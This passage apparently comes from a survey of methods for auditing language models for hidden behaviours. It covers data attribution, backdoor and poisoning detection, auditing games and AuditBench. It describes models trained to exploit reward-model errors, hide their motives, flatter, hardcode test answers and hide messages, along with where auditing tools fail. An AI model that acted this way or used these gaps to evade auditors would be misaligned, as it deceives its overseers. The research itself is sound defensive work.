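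More surprisingly, influence depended on word order. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", influential texts nearly always mentioned the office before the name. The researchers then made up a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and calculated the influence of invented training sentences. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. With the name first, the influence was much lower, and it came from the name alone, since deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference. Order also mattered in translation. An English text followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on another English-to-Mandarin translation, but putting the Mandarin first reduced it to 0.030.

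This may be because a transformer represents words it has already read in its lower layers and works out the next word in its upper ones, so the two orders update different weights. However, these experiments measured influence scores without training the model on the invented sentences. Real training on one order might teach the model the fact in the other order in ways that a local estimate misses.

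### Testing the scores by retraining on subsets

Removing one example from a large dataset rarely has an effect large enough to measure, so current tests remove many at once. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, defines as follows:

1. Choose random subsets of the training data and train a new model on each.
2. Record each model's output on the case to be explained.
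3. Predict that output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the real outputs.

Suppose four examples have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2. Adding the scores in each subset gives predictions of 4 for the first two examples, 1 for the middle two and −2 for the last two. If the retrained models' outputs are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, the order is the same and the score is a perfect 1, although the predicted differences are far too large.

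*MAGIC* (2025) scores close to 1 when the subsets leave out about 1% of the data, while the methods it is compared with often score below 0.4. It backpropagates through the entire training run, so it computes how the final output responds to each example's weight in the loss without assuming that training has converged. Its predictions get worse when the subsets leave out 20% of the data, because even an exact derivative gives only a linear approximation, which is less accurate for larger changes.

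*Bergson* (2026), which presents another software library, retrained GPT-2 400 times and obtained scores for MAGIC and EK-FAC comparable to the published ones. Retraining a commercial model that many times is hardly feasible, so for the models auditors care about most, confidence in the scores has to come from tests on smaller models.

Other recent methods avoid calculating a gradient for every training example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then looks for the training examples whose loss differs most between the copies. This measures how learning the output affects the loss on the examples, rather than how learning the examples affects the output, but the paper reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch.

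### Comparing gradients of activations

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proposes representation gradient tracing (RepT), a comparison that uses fewer computing resources. For each training example and for the bad answer, RepT takes two vectors from one layer: the activations at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. It joins these into one vector, then scores each example by the cosine similarity between its vector and the bad answer's.

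RepT's score is related to comparing weight gradients. For a single linear layer and a single token, the weight gradient is the outer product of the layer's input a and the gradient g at its output, so the dot product of two weight gradients is (a · a′)(g · g′). RepT in effect adds the two similarities instead of multiplying them, which can change the sign. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the activations have a similarity of 0.9 and the gradients have a similarity of −0.5. The product is −0.45, which means that training on the example made the answer less likely. RepT's score is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, which suggests the opposite.

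Li and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data containing planted bad examples:

- **Harmful answers:** 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones.
- **Backdoor:** 5,000 examples, of which 5% had the trigger "TY" at the start and a response with altered sentiment.
- **Factual errors:** 100 false statements among 900 ordinary examples. One version replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with Na, and another replaced Canada with Korea.

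They then started from bad answers and counted how many of the 100 highest-scoring training examples were planted. The table gives this share for Llama 2. LESS and LoGra are more recent gradient methods. LESS adjusts the gradients for the Adam training algorithm and compares only their directions.

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | Silver's symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
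| Influence functions | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.347 |
| TracIn | 0.113 | 0.065 | 0.367 |
| LESS | 0.425 | 0.085 | 0.177 |
| LoGra | 0.145 | 0.043 | 0.391 |
| RepT | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.939 |

Two other baselines, DataInf and RapidIn, stayed below 0.3 on all three tasks. RepT is also much faster than LESS, taking 0.43 hours instead of 140 when all of the model's weights were fine-tuned.

This is partly because short responses have larger weight gradients, so methods that don't correct for length tend to pick short examples. The baselines also seem sensitive to the set-up, since the paper's running-time comparison lists 0.851 for LESS on the harmful answers, twice the figure above.

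The near-perfect scores show that RepT finds examples of the same kind as the bad answer, but not that it measures influence, because Li and colleagues checked the ranking against the list of planted examples and did not retrain without the top-scoring ones. All the planted examples in a task resembled each other and differed from the rest, so a good similarity search could also score well. Finding similar examples may be enough for removing poisoned data, but it would be less useful if the cause looked nothing like the effect, as when training on insecure code makes a model give malicious advice.

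### When no example stands out

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own answers. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reply to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a warm-up on ten examples, some early answers containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus reward. In a closely matched earlier experiment, leaving the bonus answers out of training made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while leaving out the same number of random answers had no effect. The bonus answers were therefore a cause of the behaviour, and attribution should be able to find them.

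Attribution at first seemed to find the bonus answers. With a version of TracIn that compares only the directions of gradients, about 40% of the top-ranked answers were bonus answers, over four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking by the size of the gradient alone, without reference to "QZXBT", did about as well. In this kind of training, the model writes four answers to a prompt, and the group contributes no gradient if all four earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards unequal, which produced larger gradients, so attribution had found the steps at which the model learned something, regardless of what it learned.

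Nautiyal then compared individual answers to the same prompt, correcting for each answer's fluency. On three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the method ranked an answer with "QZXBT" above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time. On new answers from the second model, the figure fell from 62% to 53%. Someone who did only one run could have reported either a success or a failure. The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens alone, however, pointed in a consistent direction on all three runs, which suggests that averaging over a whole answer hides the signal.

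Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a behaviour that nobody planted. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, began to comply with some harmful requests during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers used probes on the model's activations to find the data responsible. Removing that data and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking ranking of training examples.

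The same approach can fail if the cause is spread thinly across the training data. Nautiyal, Blank and colleagues (2026) found that a model's tendency to flatter users came from across its preference data, and that probes could not filter it out without discarding much of the dataset. A slight preference for the more agreeable answer looks harmless in any one pair. As with the 250 fours, the effect comes from many examples combined, so a ranked list gives an auditor no obvious example to delete.

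The choice of method can also affect the conclusion. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. An auditor who receives such a claim from a developer should ask which other methods the developer tried.

### Searching without a bad answer

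TracIn and influence functions both need ∇L(z′), which can't be computed without an answer z′. RepT needs a bad answer for the same reason. An auditor who has never seen the hidden behaviour could trace ordinary answers, but the training examples that made a model respond to a rare trigger may have little influence on its other answers. The auditor would also need access to the training data, which developers seldom give.

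Self-influence, the measure that found the mislabelled photographs, needs no outside answer because it compares each example with itself. Koh and Liang used it to find wrong labels in a spam filter's training data. Because it finds examples that disagree with the rest of the data, it can miss poisoned examples that agree with each other. If 250 poisoned examples all teach the same response to the same trigger, the model can learn them well. Their loss and gradients then become small, and they may score no higher than ordinary text.

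## Audits of language models with planted hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Most attribution methods start from an output someone has already noticed, but in these games the auditor has to notice something first. The games are therefore the most direct test of whether a tool helps find unknown behaviour.

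### A model that exploits errors in reward models

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in imitation of human judges. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chat model can learn to exploit them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, turned this into a hidden objective for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku:

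1. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One is that recipes containing chocolate score highly, even if the dish is an omelette.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors in its answers.
3. They also trained it never to admit why it did so.

The model also exploited the other five errors and new ones that the researchers described in the prompt. The only thing these behaviours have in common is that reward models supposedly favour them, so the model had evidently learned a general objective and not just 47 separate behaviours.

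### What the four teams found

Four teams examined the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Only three could search a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with the data succeeded and the fourth failed. All three successful teams found the few documents about reward-model errors. They could then read the list in those documents, or ask the model for everything it knew about such errors.

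Four teams are too few to separate the value of the data from differences between the teams. Real training data may also lack a small set of documents that explains the whole problem.

According to Anthropic's 2025 summary of the game, one researcher on the best team found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE latents until they found one that responded to texts about reward-model errors.

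The SAE's result, which at first seemed to reveal information that the model had learned but would not output, could be reproduced without looking inside the model. Anthropic's researchers used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary search for training texts with a similar meaning. The search found the documents just as well, because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

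The SAE had a clearer advantage when the audit started from a strange answer. A search using a chocolate omelette recipe as the query found only other recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, latents for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking, and switching the reward-model latents on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is closer to what an auditor needs, although someone still has to notice that the chocolate is strange.

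### Attribution graphs of the same model

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which presents attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, also presents them for this model. A feature for reward-model errors was active on all 100 short prompts tested in chat format, whatever their subject, but on only one of the same 100 without that format. Training had apparently tied the errors to the assistant role.

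The graphs linked this and similar features to particular answers. In one case, the model added an unrequested verse about the task to its poem. Suppressing the features cut the probability of starting that verse from about 48% to 12%. In another, the model ended an answer about law schools with advice to call emergency services in 42% of completions and with advice to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

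The features mattered less for chocolate. Ordinary recipe features had stronger paths to the word, so the model seemed to have learned this behaviour directly. That fits its training, because chocolate was among the 47 errors it was trained to exhibit, while the extra verse and the emergency number were among the five it was not.

The analysts already knew the objective. They looked for features related to reward-model errors and traced answers they knew were examples of the problem. The transcoder had also learned its features from data that included the fictional documents. The graphs therefore show how a known objective affected the answers, but not that someone without this knowledge would have discovered it. However, an auditor could list the features that are active in every chat regardless of subject, which the analysts suggest is a promising way to look for ingrained traits.

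### The AuditBench models

A single model says little about how well a tool works on other behaviours. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used 56 models and an AI agent as the auditor, which made it possible to repeat the game thousands of times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours:

- **In many kinds of conversation:** flattering the user, promoting itself, encouraging emotional attachment, agreeing with users who are wrong, and growing more and more enthusiastic.
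- **On particular subjects:** withholding information that could harm animals, defending the dignity of objects, doubting AI regulation, favouring Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety.
- **In technical work:** faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, writing reward functions that an AI could tamper with, and hiding messages about AI welfare in text it takes to be training data.
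- **With particular users:** giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

Each behaviour was planted in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' first results, document-trained models confessed to their planted behaviour on about 51% of test prompts that asked about it, and conversation-trained models on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy evasive answers. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses confessions as examples to avoid, and it worked better. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two methods of training against confession give 56 models.

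The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 audits in total.

These conditions favoured the agent. It knew that there was something to find, it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model in the set had a planted behaviour. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

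### Tools that work with text

In all 13 set-ups, the agent could hold conversations with the model and write its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. One set-up offered nothing else. Four added a tool that works only with text:

- **Prefilling** lets the agent write the beginning of the model's answer.
- **User sampling** makes the model write the user's next message.
- **Text completion** makes the model continue plain text without any chat format.
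- **Petri**, an automated auditing program, supplies summaries of 50 conversations it has already held with the model.

Three more set-ups automated the first three by having another language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, run them all and give the agent the results.

### Tools that work with activations

The other five set-ups gave the agent tools that read or change activations during a forward pass.

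**The logit lens** takes the activations h from a middle layer and multiplies them by the matrix W that normally turns the final layer's activations into logits:

$$\text{early logits} = W h^{(50)}.$$

This roughly indicates which words the model would predict at layer 50. The tool reported only positions where this early prediction differed greatly from the final one, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence above 12. For comparison, a prediction that is certain of one word has a divergence of 12 from a prediction that gives that word a probability of about 6 in a million.

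The **SAE latents** tool used the same layer and ran on 50 general prompts, such as questions about the model's goals. It listed the 50 most active latents at each position. Another model removed latents related only to grammar or spelling, then discarded positions where the remaining latents had no common theme.

**Steering** applied one of two directions at every position. For honesty steering, the researchers ran the model on an honest and a dishonest answer to the same prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

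$$v = a_{\text{honest}} - a_{\text{dishonest}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + 0.75\,v .$$

A second version used the difference between answers that began with an invitation to confess and those that began with a harmless phrase. For each question it asked, the agent received a normal answer and a steered one.

**Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which they receive as part of their input. The tool queried the oracle five times with the same question at each position because the oracle's answers vary.

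None of these tools runs a backward pass through the audited model. Training the SAEs and oracles required gradients, but an agent using them never computes the gradient of an answer. AuditBench therefore tests reading and steering activations, and its results provide no direct evidence about gradient × input, attribution patching or attribution graphs.

### Generated prompts did best

The table shows how often the agent succeeded, averaged over all 56 models.

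| Tool added to conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The March 2026 version had about 37% for conversation alone and also more than 50% for the best tools. The researchers later found that faulty data had taught many KTO models to add an invented user message after their own answer, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

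The large gains came mostly from document-trained models. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded on 86.6% of audits of these models after supervised training against confession and 82.6% after KTO. This may well be because the models were trained on documents about their own behaviour and write similar text when they continue a document.

The five activation tools helped in only one of the four groups of models. On document-trained models with supervised training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models. After KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

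Models trained on conversations with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2%. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Generated prompts worked well on models that were easy to audit but hardly at all on the most difficult ones.

### When SAE latents pointed to the right subject

Access to activations helped most clearly in audits of the model that doubts AI regulation. For the version trained on documents and given supervised training not to confess, conversation alone succeeded in one of 16 audits. Adding SAE latents raised this to eight, and activation oracles raised it to 14. The first version of the results reported success rates of 88% with oracles and 0% without them.

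The SAE tool helped by giving the agent a subject to ask about. Latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government were active even on general prompts. The agent then asked about AI policy until it saw that the model objected to regulation of AI but not of other things. Ordinary questions confirmed the suspicion, so the latents did not have to explain any particular answer.

Generated prompts achieved the same result without any access to activations, succeeding in 15 of 16 audits with either prefilling or text completion.

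For the model that praises only Anthropic researchers, none of the activation tools helped. User sampling with generated prompts found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the conversation-trained version. Both versions had undergone supervised training against confession. The messages the model wrote as a user often included a claim to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies.

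### Why good evidence often went unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They showed each tool's output to a language model that already knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output was strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When prefilling, the agent often started the model's answer with words that the model would probably have chosen anyway. Generating prompts automatically removed much of this problem.

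Other tools misled the agent. Honesty steering often made models produce false confessions, which the agent spent its time investigating. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with conversation alone. Half of the agents with summaries tested ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. But Petri did help with the model that agrees with users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 out of 64.

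Even with relevant evidence, the agent didn't always guess right. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the solutions worked only on the given tests. For the model that grows more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described the change directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

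Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers measured it. A judge who knows the answer can see why a latent for programming competitions matters, while an auditor sees one technical latent among many. People had the same difficulty in the user study with dog-breed classifiers.

A more capable agent or a better tool might improve these results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the honesty-steering tool with one that uses a new set of contrasting examples and adjusts how far it moves the activations. On document-trained models, the agent then succeeded in about 83% to 91% of audits, compared with 35% to 39% with the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The poor result in AuditBench was therefore due to one implementation rather than to steering in general, although this test did not include the harder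 conversation-trained models.

### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to find, and they expect that behaviours which develop gradually in ordinary training could be harder to detect. Training made a large difference in their results. Average success across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, though each group had the same 14 behaviours.

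Marks raised a similar concern about the 2025 game in an online discussion. The documents explained explicitly why an AI might add chocolate to a recipe, so the model may have been able to state the reason more readily than one that had picked up the habit another way. When given an empty prompt, the model mentioned reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs. Marks thinks this share would have been close to zero if the documents had been part of the original pretraining data.

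A second version of the model supports this concern. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents but used a different method for the later stages. User sampling had revealed the errors in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and asking for a third-person description of the assistant had revealed them in 11.4%. Both methods almost never worked on the new model.

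One latent from a general-purpose SAE did activate when the new model exploited the errors. It also activated on the fictional documents, which links the separate behaviours to a shared cause. But on ordinary text it activated mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might well have ignored it. The researchers did not run an auditing game to test this.

Careless planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 small models with harmless planted habits. The logit lens revealed the habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. They also retrained another set of 80 models with the same hidden decision rules but a gentler method. The logit lens tended to become more useful on the models whose knowledge and conversation improved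 most. These are correlations, and the training methods may have differed in other relevant ways, but they suggest that unrealistic models can bias an evaluation in either direction.

### Fine-tuning to test for a suspected behaviour

One recent method does use backward passes, and its developers tried it on behaviours that nobody had planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, expected a model that already has a hidden behaviour to learn to show it openly with less training than a model that doesn't. They fine-tune the model on obvious examples of the behaviour but update only a random share p of the adjustable weights. They then compare the result with fine-tuning all of them:

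$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all}} .$$

If a judge scores the behaviour at 6 after training 5% of the weights and at 8 after training all of them, R is 0.75.

In the first experiment, five models had a behaviour that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody was checking the answers. Each had a matching model without the behaviour. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the pairs. But when the researchers trained 5% of the weights on 450 examples without the trigger, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its counterpart in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, using examples related but not identical to the planted behaviour.

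Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, provides a naturally arising case, as it sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. An earlier automated search had found prompts that elicit these false claims, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

Fine-tuning computes a new gradient after every small step, so it avoids the main weakness of attribution. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must name a behaviour to test. The auditor must also fine-tune the right share of the weights, because no model learns anything if the share is too small and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large. Kane and colleagues chose AuditBench models that clearly showed their planted behaviour, and they have not compared the method with other tools in a realistic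 audit.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If the auditor has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, they can look for what changed without first naming a behaviour. One approach compares the two models' logits. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an earlier method, logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference while the model writes. In its simplest form, the new logits are

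$$\ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose fine-tuning raised the logit of "Russia" from 1 to 3, while a more ordinary word stayed at 6. With α = 2, "Russia" rises to 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 and becomes the most likely word. A slight preference that might take thousands of normal answers to notice can then appear in a few amplified ones.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a related method on AuditBench, along with one that compares weights. The weight method takes the difference between each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning and keeps only its strongest component:

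$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top .$$

Here u₁ and v₁ are the directions along which fine-tuning changed the matrix most, and σ₁ is the size of that change. This improved substantially on earlier methods for document-trained models but was hardly better than the baseline for conversation-trained ones. The logit method performed equally well. It also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the earlier copy in the comparison.

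The comparison can be made without examining the models' internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model asked to describe how two models behave differently did about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually described the differences in more general terms.

### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace a list of latents with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a small error,

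$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The finished pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers trained the first copy on summaries of the passages that the activations came from, to give it a sensible starting point. Rewording the finished descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

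Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the natural language autoencoder (NLA) on the reward-model audit from 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Agents without access to the training data found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of audits with the NLA and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations and found a mention of known reward-model biases.

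This is the best evidence here that activations can reveal an objective to an auditor who doesn't know it, though most audits still failed. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained what that model had learned from the fictional documents. Its descriptions also varied by layer. Just before the middle of the model, they mentioned reward models, but two thirds of the way through they mentioned only individual habits.

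An SAE trained on the same general data did not help. It had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE only when its training data included the fictional documents.

NLA descriptions also contain made-up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. NLAs also take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

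The method has also helped with a problem that nobody planted. Researchers had noticed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they later found such examples.

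### What different kinds of access allow

What an auditor can do depends on what the developer provides:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Answers | Conversation, generated prompts, and comparison of two models' behaviour |
| Control over the text format | Prefilling, user sampling and text completion |
| Logits | Amplifying differences between two models |
| Activations | Logit lens, SAE latents, activation oracles and NLAs; also steering and ablation if the auditor can change them |
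| Gradients | Attribution to inputs and components, attribution graphs, and fine-tuning |
| Training data | Searching for suspicious examples; with gradients as well, tracing an answer to the examples behind it |

Access to a model's internals does not always help an auditor more than access to its text. In AuditBench, an agent that could use text completion with generated prompts did better on average than an agent with any of the activation tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which access to the models' text was not enough for auditors to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

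Gradients are most useful once the auditor has chosen something to explain, as Dupré la Tour and Mossing did with malicious advice. Fine-tuning requires only a suspected behaviour. Developers could also let auditors fine-tune a model without releasing its weights, as some companies already do for customers through an online service. Kane and colleagues suggest extending such services so that auditors can limit how many weights change.

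More access can make an audit worse if it leads the auditor to look in the wrong place. In the NLA experiments, agents that could search only the pretraining data often tried the query "reward model" and found the fictional documents almost at once. Agents that could also search data from later training stages did worse, because they expected misbehaviour to come from those stages and spent most of their searches there.
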